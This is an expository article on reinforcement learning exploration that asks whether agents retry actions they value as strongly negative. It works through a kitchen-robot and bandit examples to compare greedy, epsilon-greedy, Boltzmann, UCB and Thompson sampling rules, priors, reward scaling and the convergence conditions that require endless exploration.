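# Whether Reinforcement Learning Agents Explore Actions They Value as Strongly Negative

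## What it means to explore an action that looks bad

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and over time it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in total. Nobody tells it which action would have been best. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey*, treat this as the main difference from supervised learning, in which training examples come with the right answers. The agent has to gather its own experience of what actions do.

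That is awkward when some actions do damage. For example, a kitchen robot needs a pan every morning. It can lift one off the stove or, more slowly, fetch one from a cupboard. On its first morning it reaches for the stove, but the burner happens to be on. The heat damages its gripper, and it receives a reward of −10. Will its learning rule ever make it reach for the stove again?

Whether a robot should return to a stove that burned it depends on how often the burner is on. If it is always on, each further attempt adds damage. But suppose the burner is on one morning in twenty, a burn earns −10, a pan from a cold stove earns +2, and a pan from the cupboard always earns +1. The stove then earns 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 10 = 1.4 on average, so a robot that never goes back loses an average of 0.4 every morning. Denrell and March (2001) named this pattern the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information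 Restriction*. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell explained that a learner that pursues what it values and avoids the rest will correct its overestimates, because it keeps encountering evidence against them, but not its underestimates.

### Rewards, values and estimates

An agent's state is the situation it is in, and its policy is the rule that gives each action its probability in each state. Kaelbling and colleagues give a made-up example of an agent interacting with its environment. In state 65, the agent takes action 2, receives 7 units of reward and moves to state 15. There it takes action 1, loses 4 units and returns to state 65, where action 2 now brings 5 units and leads to state 44. The same action in the same state had two different results. This is normal in reinforcement learning, so a single trial shows little about how good an action is.

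The agent's choice depends on action values. An action value is the total future reward that the agent expects if it takes a given action in a given state. A scorched gripper might reduce reward by only 1 unit at first but then lead to ten mornings without any pan, and the value of reaching for the stove includes all of these losses. Later rewards usually count for somewhat less. *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (Murphy, 2024) gives the example of a 1% discount per step, under which a reward of 1 that is 15 steps away counts as 0.86.

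The agent does not know the true values, so it keeps estimates. In the simplest case the estimate is the average of the rewards so far, and the agent can update it with one line of arithmetic, in which N is the visit count, the number of times it has now tried the action:

new estimate = old estimate + (reward − old estimate) / N

After the burn, N is 1 and the robot's estimate for the stove is −10. A second try on a cold morning would raise it to −4. The robot would need twelve cold mornings in a row at the stove to raise the average above the cupboard's +1. But a robot that always takes the action with the highest estimate will not try the stove again.

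Much of the theory concerns bandits, learning problems named after slot machines, in which an agent chooses repeatedly and each choice has no consequences beyond its immediate reward. In the version that Kaelbling and colleagues describe, the agent has a fixed number of pulls on several machines, each of which pays 1 or 0 with its own unknown probability, and a bad choice only wastes a pull. Multi-step problems are harder because an action also changes the state. Poole and Mackworth, in the textbook section *Exploration and Exploitation*, point out that early estimates may be unrepresentative when rewards are delayed. An action can look terrible at first only because the agent does not yet know what to do afterwards.

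In both settings the agent faces a tradeoff between exploiting, which means taking the action it currently values highest, and exploring, which means taking another action, whether by chance or to learn something. The benefit of exploring depends largely on how long the agent will keep choosing, because a wrong early estimate does more harm the longer the agent acts on it.

### Many trials, one trial, none

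An agent can hold a very low value for an action on quite different grounds, and the number alone does not reveal them.

Suppose the robot has reached for the stove a hundred times and burned itself on nearly all of them. Its low estimate is close to the truth, and another try would teach it almost nothing. After only one burn, the estimate may be just as low, but bad luck could have produced it. To tell these cases apart, an agent needs a visit count as well as an average or, better, a posterior, which is a probability distribution over what is true given the data so far.

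Slot machines that pay 1 or 0 show the difference between an action that looks bad after one try and one that looks bad after many. If the agent starts out treating every payoff probability as equally likely, then after n pulls and w wins its best estimate of that probability is (w + 1) / (n + 2). The estimate is 1/3 after one losing pull and 1/102 after a hundred, although the average payoff is zero in both cases. Suppose another machine is known to pay 40% of the time. The chance that the machine with one loss is better than this one is 0.6², or 36%. After ten straight losses the chance is 0.36%, and after a hundred it is below one in 10²².

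Those chances can make it rational to try the losing machine again. Kaelbling and colleagues describe the exact method, which works backwards from the last pull and at each point chooses the machine with the higher expected total, counting the value of what the agent would learn from the result. When the choice is between the machine that pays 40% and the one that lost its only pull, the agent should stay with the known machine if it has one or two pulls left. With three left, the two choices tie. With four left, it should try the loser again, for an expected total of 1.64, against 1.60 for staying with the known machine. The agent's choice involves no randomness, because the retry is justified by the value of the information. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of pulls, so practical agents use cruder rules.

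The crudest strategy is to always take the action with the highest estimated value. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that if the best action gives poor results early on, the agent can stop trying it and never learn that it is best. One common remedy is to start all estimates high, so that untried actions look attractive. Poole and Mackworth warn that this may not be enough when results are noisy, because a good action can still get a low estimate by chance and never recover.

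An agent may also predict a low value for an action it has never tried, based on very little evidence. *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (Rashid, Peng and colleagues, 2020) describes two sources of such predictions. The first is the starting values of neural networks, which large agents use in place of a table of values. Their outputs normally start near zero, which is the lowest possible value in a task with no negative rewards. The second is that, during training, the network generalises from actions it has data on to actions it has no data on, in ways that are hard to foresee. Rashid and colleagues set ten small networks to output a high value everywhere, trained them on the same few data points, and found that their predictions away from those points differed greatly. After one burn, a robot with such a network might assign a very low value to touching the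 kettle, even if it has never touched the kettle before.

### Why the sign alone decides nothing

An agent chooses among actions by comparing their values with each other, not with zero, so a strongly negative value does not by itself rule an action out. If the robot's options are worth −50 and −52, it takes the −50, just as it would take 50 over 48. In a task that gives a reward of −1 for every step until the goal, every action has a negative value, and the agent still acts. Adding the same constant to every value changes neither the actions' ranking nor the differences between their values, and the common exploration rules depend only on these.

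How bad an action looks depends on its value gap, the difference between its estimated value and that of the best available action. This gap has to be compared with the uncertainty of the estimates. If an action's rewards typically vary by 5 units around their true average, the estimate after one trial is typically off by about 5, so a gap of 3 could easily be bad luck. After a hundred trials, the typical error is 0.5, so the same gap is six times the error and almost certainly real.

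Adding a constant to every reward can change how an agent explores, even when the best policy stays the same. In a task without end, the constant shifts all values equally, and *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) shows that the best policy is unchanged. (In a task that the agent can finish early or late, the constant does change the problem, because a bonus on every step rewards the agent for taking longer.) But the agent's starting estimates do not shift with the rewards, and the paper shows that lowering all rewards has the same effect as raising those estimates. Everything the agent has tried then looks worse than what it has not tried, so it explores more. Raising all rewards makes it stick to what it knows. In a grid world whose only reward was in the far corner, a downward shift made learning markedly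 faster.

An example from Rashid and colleagues also shows this, and in this case the sign of a reward matters only in relation to the agent's starting estimates. One action gives a reward of 0.1 and the other gives 1. The agent starts with an estimate of zero for both and always takes the action with the higher estimate. The estimate for whichever action it tries first rises above zero, so it never tries the other. Subtracting 2 from both rewards makes the first action's estimate fall below zero instead, so the agent tries the other action too before settling on the better one. Negative rewards can therefore drive exploration, and an action can stay untried forever even when every reward is positive.

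### Stored values and stored probabilities

The agent described so far uses a value-based method, meaning it keeps a value for each action and chooses by comparing them. The best-known such method is Q-learning, which updates the estimate for an action from the reward received plus the highest estimated value available in the next state. Policy-based methods instead adjust the probabilities of actions directly. The most common form, the policy gradient, raises the probability of an action that brought more reward than expected and lowers the probability of one that brought less. Murphy also lists hybrids that learn both a policy and values.

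A purely policy-based agent has no number that represents how bad an action is. The nearest counterpart is a low probability, but bad actions don't always have low probabilities, and some good actions do. Kaelbling and colleagues describe one of the oldest policy-based rules, the linear reward-inaction algorithm. When an action succeeds, the algorithm moves its probability a fixed fraction of the way towards 1 and shrinks all the others in proportion. When an action fails, nothing changes. If the kitchen robot learned this way, getting burned would not change the probability that it touches the stove. That probability would fall only because the cupboard kept succeeding: from an even start and with a fraction of 10%, fifty successes at the cupboard would bring it down to about 0.26%. It would fall just as far if touching the stove were a good action that the robot had never tried. Kaelbling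 and colleagues report that the algorithm always settles permanently on one action, which may be the wrong one, although a small enough fraction makes that as unlikely as desired.

For an agent of this kind, exploring actions that it values as strongly negative means still sampling actions that its training has made rare. Most reinforcement learning for language models trains such agents.

### Exploration that ignores values and exploration that uses them

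Exploration is value-blind if it ignores the value estimates when it picks what to try. The standard example is epsilon-greedy, which takes the highest-valued action most of the time but, with a small probability epsilon, picks at random from all the actions. Kaelbling and colleagues note the usual objection that a random pick is as likely to be a clearly hopeless action as a promising one. Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021) add in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* that random exploration can select unsafe actions repeatedly, which matters most for physical systems such as robots.

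In value-guided exploration, the agent chooses actions based on its value estimates or its uncertainty about them. Boltzmann exploration chooses at random but gives more weight to actions with higher estimated values. Upper confidence bound methods add an uncertainty bonus to each estimate and choose the action with the highest total. Thompson sampling draws one possible world from the posterior and acts as if it were the true one. Murphy compares Boltzmann exploration with epsilon-greedy when there are two actions. With an epsilon of 0.1, epsilon-greedy chooses the worse action 5% of the time whether the values are 4.9 and 5.1 or 1 and 9. Boltzmann exploration, at the temperature Murphy uses, chooses it 45% of the time in the first case and almost never in the second.

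Amin and colleagues classify exploration differently. They call it "blind" when it uses neither rewards nor any other information, which is close to "value-blind" as used here. They also report Thrun's older division between directed methods, which use knowledge gathered for the purpose of exploring, and undirected ones, which do not. Boltzmann exploration counts as undirected because it considers how bad an action looks but not whether that estimate comes from one trial or a hundred, a difference that matters a lot for a burned robot.

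### Possible, frequent, chosen

Disputes over whether an agent would return to the stove tend to run together three questions with separate answers.

One question is whether the agent's probability of choosing the action is above zero. For many exploration rules it clearly is. A proof that an agent with unlimited time would try every action infinitely often answers only this question.

Another question is whether the probability is large enough to matter in a realistic run. Under epsilon-greedy with ten actions and an epsilon of 0.1, the robot reaches for the stove on 1% of mornings, or a few times a year. Under Boltzmann exploration with a temperature of 1 and a choice between stove and cupboard, the 11-unit gap reduces the chance to about one in 60,000, which at one decision a day means an average wait of about 164 years. Both probabilities are above zero, but the robot is likely to burn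 its gripper within its working life only under epsilon-greedy.

Finally, it matters whether the agent tries the action because of random noise or by its own choice. Random touches happen even when there is nothing left to learn, and they stop if the randomness is switched off. If the agent touches because it is uncertain, as when it retries the losing slot machine with four pulls left, it needs no randomness and does so less often as evidence accumulates. Boltzmann exploration falls in between, since the agent picks at random but with probabilities that depend on its value estimates. An agent that can predict how the touch would affect it, including its later learning, may have further reasons for or against trying it.

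## The chance of choosing a badly valued action in a single decision

Suppose an agent has ten actions and values one at +1, eight at 0 and the last at −10. It knows the first nine values exactly but has only an estimate of the tenth, whose rewards vary around their true average with a standard deviation of 1. The tenth action's value gap, its distance below the best action, is therefore 11. The chance that the agent takes the tenth action on its next move ranges from exactly zero to certainty, depending on the exploration rule and on where the −10 came from.

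### Greedy and epsilon-greedy

Under the greedy rule, the agent looks up its estimate Q(a) for every action a and takes the highest:

chosen action = the a with the largest Q(a)

In the example that is always the +1 action, so the chance of the −10 action is zero.

An epsilon-greedy agent with K actions makes a uniform random draw with probability ε, so for any action other than the current best

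P(a) = ε / K

With ε = 0.05 and ten actions, the agent chooses the action valued at −10 with probability 0.05 / 10 = 0.5%, or one decision in 200 on average. Each of the eight actions valued at 0 has the same chance. If the agent valued the bad action at −10,000, the chance of choosing it would still be 0.5%.

This figure depends only on epsilon and the number of actions. With a thousand actions, the chance drops to 1 in 20,000. Some versions draw only from the actions that are not currently best, which with ten actions gives 0.05 / 9, or 0.56%. Designers often lower epsilon as the agent gains experience. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) analysed a version in which epsilon eventually shrinks in proportion to one over the number of decisions, in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. Lowering epsilon makes the agent explore the bad action less often, but it reduces exploration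 of every other action too, regardless of estimated value.

### Boltzmann exploration

A Boltzmann agent divides each estimate by a temperature τ, takes the exponential of the result as the action's weight, and picks each action with a probability equal to its share of the total weight:

P(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ) / [sum of exp(Q(b)/τ) over all actions b]

At a temperature of 1, the best action has a weight of e¹ = 2.718, each of the eight middling actions has a weight of 1, and the bad action has a weight of e⁻¹⁰ = 0.0000454. The total is 10.718, so the chance of choosing the bad action is 0.0000454 / 10.718, or about 4 in a million. At a temperature of 5, the best action's weight falls to 1.221, the middling actions' weights stay at 1, and the bad action's weight rises to 0.135. The total is then 9.357, and the chance of choosing the bad action is 1.4%.

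The probability of choosing the bad action now depends on the size of the gap. With two actions, the worse one has probability 1 / (1 + e^(gap/τ)), where τ is the temperature. *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2017) uses this form in its analysis. When the gap is large, widening it by 2.3 times the temperature makes the action about a tenth as likely. The probability also depends on the other actions. Without the eight middling actions, the bad action's chance at a temperature of 1 would be 1.7 in 100,000, about four times as high, because those eight take up most of the probability.

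The temperature sets how strongly the gap in value affects the choice. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) describes the rule as greedy at a temperature of zero and uniformly random as the temperature goes to infinity. In that limit, the bad action would have a 10% chance. Raising the temperature makes the agent choose bad actions more often, but it also makes the agent choose the best action less often. To give the −10 action the 0.5% chance it has under epsilon-greedy, the agent needs a temperature of about 3.3, and it then takes the best action only 14% of the time, compared with 95.5% under epsilon-greedy.

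*Dealing with uncertainty* (2023) describes Max-Boltzmann exploration, which Wiering proposed in 1999 and which combines the ε-greedy and Boltzmann rules. The agent takes the highest-valued action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise draws from the Boltzmann distribution. With ε = 0.05 and a temperature of 5, it chooses the bad action with probability 0.05 × 1.4%, or about 1 in 1,400, and the best action more than 95% of the time.

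Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues consider it a crucial shortcoming that Boltzmann exploration does not account for uncertainty in the agent's estimates. The agent would have exactly the same choice probabilities if it added a random number to each estimate and chose the action with the highest sum, with the random numbers drawn from the bell-like Gumbel distribution and multiplied by the temperature. Uncertainty has no effect because this noise is equally large for an action the agent has tried once and for one it has tried a thousand times.

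### Upper confidence bounds

Upper confidence bound methods do use the visit count. The best-known version is UCB1, which Auer and colleagues designed for rewards between 0 and 1. The agent first takes every action once. From then on it computes an index for each action and takes the action with the highest index:

index(a) = average reward of a + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the number of decisions so far and n is the number of times the agent has taken action a. The second term, the bonus, shrinks each time the agent takes the action and grows slowly while it takes others. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the bonus in such bounds as a limit that the error in the estimate very probably won't exceed. The index is therefore an optimistic value for the action that is still consistent with the data.

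The rule involves no randomness once ties are settled, so the chance of the bad action in any given decision is either 0 or 1, and what needs working out is when it switches. In the example, the agent knows the first nine values exactly, so they need no bonus and the best index is 1. If the agent has tried the tenth action once and received −10, it goes back when

−10 + √(2 ln t) > 1

So √(2 ln t) must exceed 11, which requires ln t to exceed 121 / 2 = 60.5, and t to exceed e^60.5, or about 1.9 × 10²⁶. An agent making a million decisions per second would need about 6 trillion years. Still, the agent will return to the action if it runs long enough. *Extended UCB Policies for Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2011) explains that when an agent tries an action too rarely compared with the logarithm of t, the bonus comes to dominate the index, and the agent tries the action again.

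This waiting time is very sensitive to the constant in the bonus, because the constant is in an exponent. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) presents UCB1 with a bonus of √(3 ln t / 2n), which is only 13% smaller. With that bonus, the agent returns after about 10³⁵ decisions, over 500 million times as many as with the larger bonus. Auer and colleagues also tried a tuned variant with a bonus of at most √(ln t / 4n). It did substantially better than UCB1 in nearly all of their experiments, although they could not prove a guarantee for it. With this variant, the agent in the ten-action example would not return until at least decision 10²¹⁰.

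The constant can also be too small for the problem. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) notes that the same approach works for other reward distributions if the bonus comes from a bound that suits them. Auer and colleagues' proof assumes rewards between 0 and 1, which have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, half that of the noise in the example. To keep the proof's safety margin, the agent would have to double its bonus. It would then return to the badly valued action once ln t exceeds 121 / 8, after about 3.7 million decisions, which an agent that learns in simulation can easily reach.

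Some other confidence-bound rules never return to the bad action. *Reinforcement Learning*, by Kaelbling and colleagues, describes interval estimation, in which the agent takes the action whose confidence interval has the highest upper end. The confidence level is fixed, so an action's interval doesn't widen while the agent takes other actions. At 99% confidence, the upper end for the bad action stays at about −7.4 after one visit.

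### Thompson sampling

According to *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025), Thompson introduced his method in 1933 for assigning treatments in medical trials. It alternates between random sampling and Bayes' rule. When the agent describes its uncertainty with normal distributions, each decision goes as follows:

1. For every action, the agent holds a posterior for the action's true average reward, with a mean and a standard deviation.
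2. It draws one number from each posterior.
3. It takes the action with the highest draw.
4. It uses the reward to update that action's posterior.

Suppose the agent started with a prior of mean m and standard deviation s, the rewards have noise with standard deviation σ, and n rewards have averaged r. The update is then

posterior variance = 1 / (1/s² + n/σ²)

posterior mean = posterior variance × (m/s² + n·r/σ²)

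If the prior is very wide, the posterior mean is the average reward r and the posterior standard deviation is σ/√n. The agent draws a plausible average reward from this posterior. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) warns against the common mistake of reading this draw as a plausible single reward. Uncertainty about the average shrinks with each trial, even though single rewards remain noisy.

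In the example, the agent's draws for the nine known actions always equal their known values. The bad action therefore wins exactly when its own draw exceeds 1:

P(bad action) = chance that a normal draw lands more than (gap / posterior standard deviation) standard deviations above its mean

After one visit the posterior standard deviation is 1, so the draw has to land at least 11 standard deviations above the mean, which has a probability of about 1.9 × 10⁻²⁸. If the agent has never tried the action, and −10 is only the centre of a broad guess with a standard deviation of 10, the draw has to land only 1.1 standard deviations above the mean, which happens 13.6% of the time. The agent would then take the action about once in seven decisions until it has a result, even though the estimate and the gap are the same as before. With even greater uncertainty, the chance would approach 50%.

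*Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) gives an example in which the best action's value is uncertain too. One action has an estimated value of 0 and the other 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between their sampled values has a standard deviation of √2, so Thompson sampling takes the lower-valued action 8% of the time. If that action's standard deviation rises to 5, Thompson sampling takes it 35% of the time. A Boltzmann agent with a temperature of 1 would take it 12% of the time in both cases.

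UCB and Thompson sampling both give extreme results in the ten-action example because they depend on the gap measured in standard errors, here 11, and on half its square, 60.5. UCB returns to the action after e^60.5 decisions, and the Thompson probability is e^(−60.5) divided by about 28. Because the gap is squared, both rules almost never retry an action when the gap is large compared with the uncertainty, but they retry it much sooner when the gap is smaller. If the single trial had brought −2 instead of −10, the gap would be 3, UCB would return after 90 decisions, and the Thompson probability would be about 1 in 740.

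### Writing off an action

Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, use the term "dithering" for exploration that randomly disturbs the greedy choice, including epsilon-greedy and Boltzmann exploration. They acknowledge that dithering produces data on actions with low estimated values, but they object that a dithering agent never "writes off" an action and can keep sampling it long after the data have made clear that it is inferior. An agent that does write off actions takes one only if it expects a good reward, useful information, or both. On this view, an action that looks bad is worth trying only while the agent is sufficiently unsure that it is bad.

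The table below shows this difference by keeping the estimate at −10 and changing only the amount of evidence. In the first column, the agent has never tried the action and −10 is a starting guess, with a standard deviation of 10 for Thompson sampling. In the other two columns, −10 is the average of the rewards the agent has received from the action.

| Rule | Never tried | Tried once | Tried 100 times |
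|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.05 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Boltzmann, temperature 1 | 4 in a million | 4 in a million | 4 in a million |
| Boltzmann, temperature 5 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| UCB, bonus √(2 ln t / n) | certain, in the initial round | only after 2 × 10²⁶ decisions | only after 10²⁶²⁷ decisions |
| Thompson sampling | 14% | 2 in 10²⁸ | about 1 in 10²⁶³⁰ |

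Under epsilon-greedy, the chance of choosing a badly valued action depends on neither the gap in estimated value nor the amount of evidence behind the estimate. Under Boltzmann exploration, it depends only on the gap. At a temperature of 1, a Boltzmann agent is therefore about 30,000 times less likely than a Thompson sampling agent to try the untested action, but vastly more likely to repeat one that has already failed a hundred times. Which of these two agents is more cautious depends on how much evidence each has.

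Thompson sampling and UCB can still choose an action after many bad results. A normal distribution has no upper limit, so the Thompson agent always has some chance of drawing a number above 1, and UCB's bonus grows without limit. With both methods, however, further bad results keep lowering the chance of another try, whereas under dithering with fixed settings that chance stops falling once the estimate has settled.

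An agent may also rarely choose an action whose estimated value is only moderately lower than the best. Russo and colleagues consider three actions that pay 1 or 0. The agent has tried the first two a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and the third only five times, with two successes. The second and third actions therefore have the same average, 0.4, but Thompson sampling chooses the three actions with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. It chooses the third more often than the second because five trials leave a real possibility that the third is better than the first. Epsilon-greedy would choose the second and third with equal probability, as would a Boltzmann agent that used the average rewards. *Efficient Exploration through Bayesian Deep Q-Networks* (2018) also criticizes Boltzmann exploration for this, using an example of two actions with similar estimates but very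 different uncertainties.

With a small change to Boltzmann exploration, the chance of choosing a bad action shrinks toward zero as the agent tries it more often. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues start from the version in which the agent adds Gumbel noise to each estimate, and divide the noise by the square root of the action's visit count. If the noise constant is 1, the chance of choosing the bad action in the example is on the order of 1 in 100,000 after one visit and 1 in 10⁴⁸ after a hundred.

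Dithering has nevertheless been common. In 2017, Osband and colleagues described it as the most widely used form of exploration in reinforcement learning, and attributed this mainly to a lack of computationally efficient alternatives for complex problems. *MaxInfoRL* (2024) still calls Boltzmann exploration the basis of many algorithms. A typical value network outputs one number per action and no measure of uncertainty, so designers have to add such a measure before an agent can rule out actions.

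An agent can also misjudge its uncertainty by relying on visit counts. The σ/√n formula assumes that rewards are independent samples from the same distribution, as they are in a bandit. Moerland and colleagues point out that in a task with several steps, many visits should not make the agent certain of an action's value while it is still unsure about its later choices. For example, a robot might pick up a heavy pan a hundred times and drop it every time because it has not yet learned to hold it level. If it relied only on visit counts, it would wrongly conclude that picking up the pan is a bad action. Osband and colleagues add that an agent can also reject an action too soon if it considers only what it would learn from the next step, because the useful information may come many steps later.

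### Starting values and priors

An agent that never acts randomly can still take a bad action repeatedly if its starting estimate for that action is too high. How long this lasts depends on how the agent updates its estimates. With the plain average from the kitchen example, the first reward replaces the starting estimate, so a greedy agent that starts with an estimate of +20 for the bad action takes it once, receives −10 and stops.

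Many agents instead move their estimate a fixed fraction α of the way towards each new reward. The notes *Multi-armed bandit* show that the starting value then keeps a weight of (1 − α)ⁿ after n tries. Suppose α is 0.1 and the bad action returns −10 every time. From a start of +20, the estimate after n tries is −10 + 30 × 0.9ⁿ. It is still +1.6 after nine tries and falls below +1 after the tenth, so the greedy agent takes the bad action ten times in a row. From a start of +5, it would take it three times.

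A pessimistic start has the opposite effect. If an untried action starts with a value of −10, a greedy agent never takes it, and the two dithering rules treat it as if the −10 came from long experience. UCB1 is unaffected because it tries every action once before comparing them. For Thompson sampling, the result depends on how confident the agent is in its low initial estimate. With a prior standard deviation of 10, it tries the action 14% of the time, but with a standard deviation of 1, the chance is 2 in 10²⁸, as small as if it had already tried the action and received −10.

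A confident, optimistic prior can make a Thompson agent more likely to retry an action after a bad reward. Suppose the agent's prior for the action has a mean of +5 and a standard deviation of 1. After one reward of −10, the prior and the reward count equally, so the posterior mean is −2.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71. The chance of another try is then about 4 in 10 million, which is small but some 10²¹ times larger than under a very wide prior.

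A prior can also make the probability of choosing a badly valued action exactly zero. Russo and colleagues note that Thompson sampling chooses each action with the posterior probability that it is the best one. Suppose the designers give the agent a prior for the tenth action that covers only values between −20 and 0. The agent then assigns zero probability to that action being better than one known to be worth +1, so it never chooses it. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each value by how well that value explains the data, so a value that starts at zero probability stays there. If the action is really worth +3, the agent will never find out.

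### Reward scale and assumed noise

Changing the units of reward can change how an agent explores. If a designer multiplies all the values in the example by ten, epsilon-greedy still gives the bad action 0.5%. For a Boltzmann agent whose temperature stays at 1, the chance drops from 4 in a million to about 2 in 10⁴⁸. If the designer divides the values by ten instead, it rises to 3.9%. Multiplying the rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing the temperature by ten, so a temperature means little without the scale of the rewards. (Moerland and colleagues describe Boltzmann exploration as sensitive to translation of the rewards, but adding a constant to every value leaves the gaps, and so the shares, unchanged.)

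UCB and Thompson sampling are unaffected by a change of units if the designer also rescales the bonus or the assumed noise. In *Exploration and Exploitation*, Poole and Mackworth advise choosing the constant in either rule to match the size of the values. Without this adjustment, a change of units can make an agent that explores often stop exploring, or the reverse.

The assumed noise matters even when the units are right. The ten-action example assumes that rewards vary by about 1 around their average, so an action worth more than +1 would almost never give a reward of −10. But the stove in the kitchen gives either +2 or −10, so a single −10 is quite compatible with its average of 1.4.

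Suppose the kitchen robot uses UCB1 with a bonus 12 times as large, to match the 12-unit range of its rewards. It burns itself on the stove on the first morning, then uses the cupboard, which always pays +1, for the next five. After six decisions, the stove's index is −10 + 12 × √(2 ln 6), or 12.7, and the cupboard's is 1 + 12 × √(2 ln 6 / 5), or 11.2. The robot therefore chooses the stove again on the seventh morning, because its index is higher.

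A Thompson robot can do something similar if it has the right model. Suppose it knows that a cupboard pan gives a reward of +1 and that the stove gives either +2 or, if there is a burn, −10. At first, it treats every probability p of a burn as equally likely. The stove is better on average when 2 − 12p > 1, or p < 1/12. After one burn, the posterior probability that p is below 1/12 is (1/12)², so the robot has a 1 in 144 chance of reaching for the stove each morning until it has a new result. A second burn would reduce that chance to 1 in 1,728.

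## How often a badly valued action is tried in the long run

At a temperature of 1, the Boltzmann agent in the ten-action example has a 4 in a million chance of taking the −10 action at each decision. That chance never falls, so an agent with unlimited time will keep taking the action, though rarely. If the chance shrinks over time, as it does when a designer lowers epsilon, whether the agent keeps taking the action depends on how fast the chance shrinks.

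### When small chances add up to certainty

Let p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on be the agent's chances of taking the action at its first, second and third decisions. Their sum up to decision T is the expected number of tries in T decisions. Whether the tries ever stop also depends on this sum, through two results that MathWorld's *Borel-Cantelli Lemma* states together:

- If p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite, then with probability 1 the agent takes the action only finitely many times.
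- If the sum is infinite and the choices are independent of each other, then with probability 1 the agent takes the action infinitely many times.

If the sum of the probabilities is finite, the chance of any try after decision m is at most the sum of the terms after m, which shrinks to zero as m grows. If the sum is infinite, the chance of no try from decision m through decision T is (1 − pₘ) × … × (1 − p_T), which is at most exp(−(pₘ + … + p_T)). This goes to zero as T grows, so another try always comes.

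The independence condition matters because, without it, an agent can stop taking the bad action even if the chances of taking it add up to infinity. MathWorld's counterexample amounts to an agent that draws one random number between 0 and 1 at the start of its life and takes the bad action at decision n whenever that number is below 1/n. The chances are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which have an infinite sum, but an agent that drew 0.22 takes the action at its first four decisions and never again.

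A learning agent's choices are not independent either, because each result changes its estimates and therefore its later choices. In *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) use an extended version of the lemma that works with the chance of the action at each decision, given everything that has happened so far. The agent takes the action infinitely often on runs where these chances add up to infinity, and eventually stops taking it on all other runs. For the agent that drew 0.22, the chances are 1 for the first four decisions after the draw and 0 from then on, so they add up to 4.

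In the ten-action example, an epsilon-greedy agent takes the −10 action with probability ε/10. Over a million decisions, it will take that action fewer times on average if ε shrinks faster.

An epsilon-greedy agent with ten actions and a constant epsilon of 0.05 takes an action it values badly about 5,000 times in its first million decisions, and about 5,000 times more in the next million.

With ε = 1/t, where t is the number of the decision, the expected number of tries in a million decisions is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000) / 10, or about 1.4. The sum grows without limit as the run gets longer, so an agent that runs forever will take the action infinitely often. However, each further expected try requires a run about 22,000 times as long, and about 24% of agents will not have taken the action after a million decisions.

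With ε = 1/t², the chances of exploring the action at each decision add up to π²/60, or 0.164, over all time. The chance that the agent ever explores it is therefore at most 16%. Most of this comes from the first decision, when ε is 1 and the chance is 10%. The chance that the agent ever explores the action after the first hundred decisions is about 1 in 1,000.

According to the lecture notes *Exploration*, practitioners usually instead let the agent act randomly for an initial period, then lower epsilon gradually from a value such as 1 to a small value such as 0.05. Epsilon then stays at 0.05, so in the long run the agent behaves as it would under the constant schedule. The notes also give the average loss per decision, which is epsilon times the average value gap across all actions. In the example, the gaps are 0 for the best action, 1 for each of the eight middling ones and 11 for the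 bad one, so the agent loses 0.095 per decision on average. The bad action, one of ten, accounts for 58% of this loss.

### Why convergence proofs require endless visits

Q-learning is guaranteed to find the true action values only if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Singh and colleagues note that Q-learning places no other strong requirement on how the agent behaves during learning. The agent could even choose actions uniformly at random forever.

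Each update moves an action's estimate a fraction α of the way towards the new result. If the agent stops trying an action after a hundred attempts, the estimate keeps whatever error it has at that point. Part of that error comes from the starting value and part from luck in the hundred results. The proof therefore requires the fractions α to add up to infinity, so that the starting value loses all its weight, and their squares to add up to a finite number, so that the noise averages out. Setting α to 1/n on the nth try meets both conditions, but only if the agent keeps trying the action forever. An error in one state can also spread to the states before it, because their action values depend on the values in the states that follow.

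The proof also has to work for every set of rewards, including those in which the neglected action is the best. In a particular task, an agent may do very well without meeting the condition. Singh and colleagues point out that a greedy agent does not in general converge to the best policy, yet greedy learning had produced what was then the world's best backgammon program.

Trying everything infinitely often conflicts with behaving well, since an agent that keeps exploring at a constant rate never settles on the best actions. Singh and colleagues therefore define a class of exploration rules that they call "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration", or GLIE. A rule belongs to this class if

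1. the agent takes every action infinitely often in every state that it visits infinitely often, and
2. in the limit, the agent takes the highest-valued action with probability 1.

One rule that meets both conditions is epsilon-greedy with ε = c/n, where c is a constant between 0 and 1 and n is the number of visits to the current state. The count has to be separate for each state. Suppose a robot comes to the kitchen less and less often, at decisions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. If ε were 1/t at decision t, it would be 1/i² on the ith visit to the kitchen, and the robot would eventually stop exploring there while it kept exploring elsewhere. With ε = c/n, it is c/i on the ith visit, which falls slowly enough that the robot never stops exploring there.

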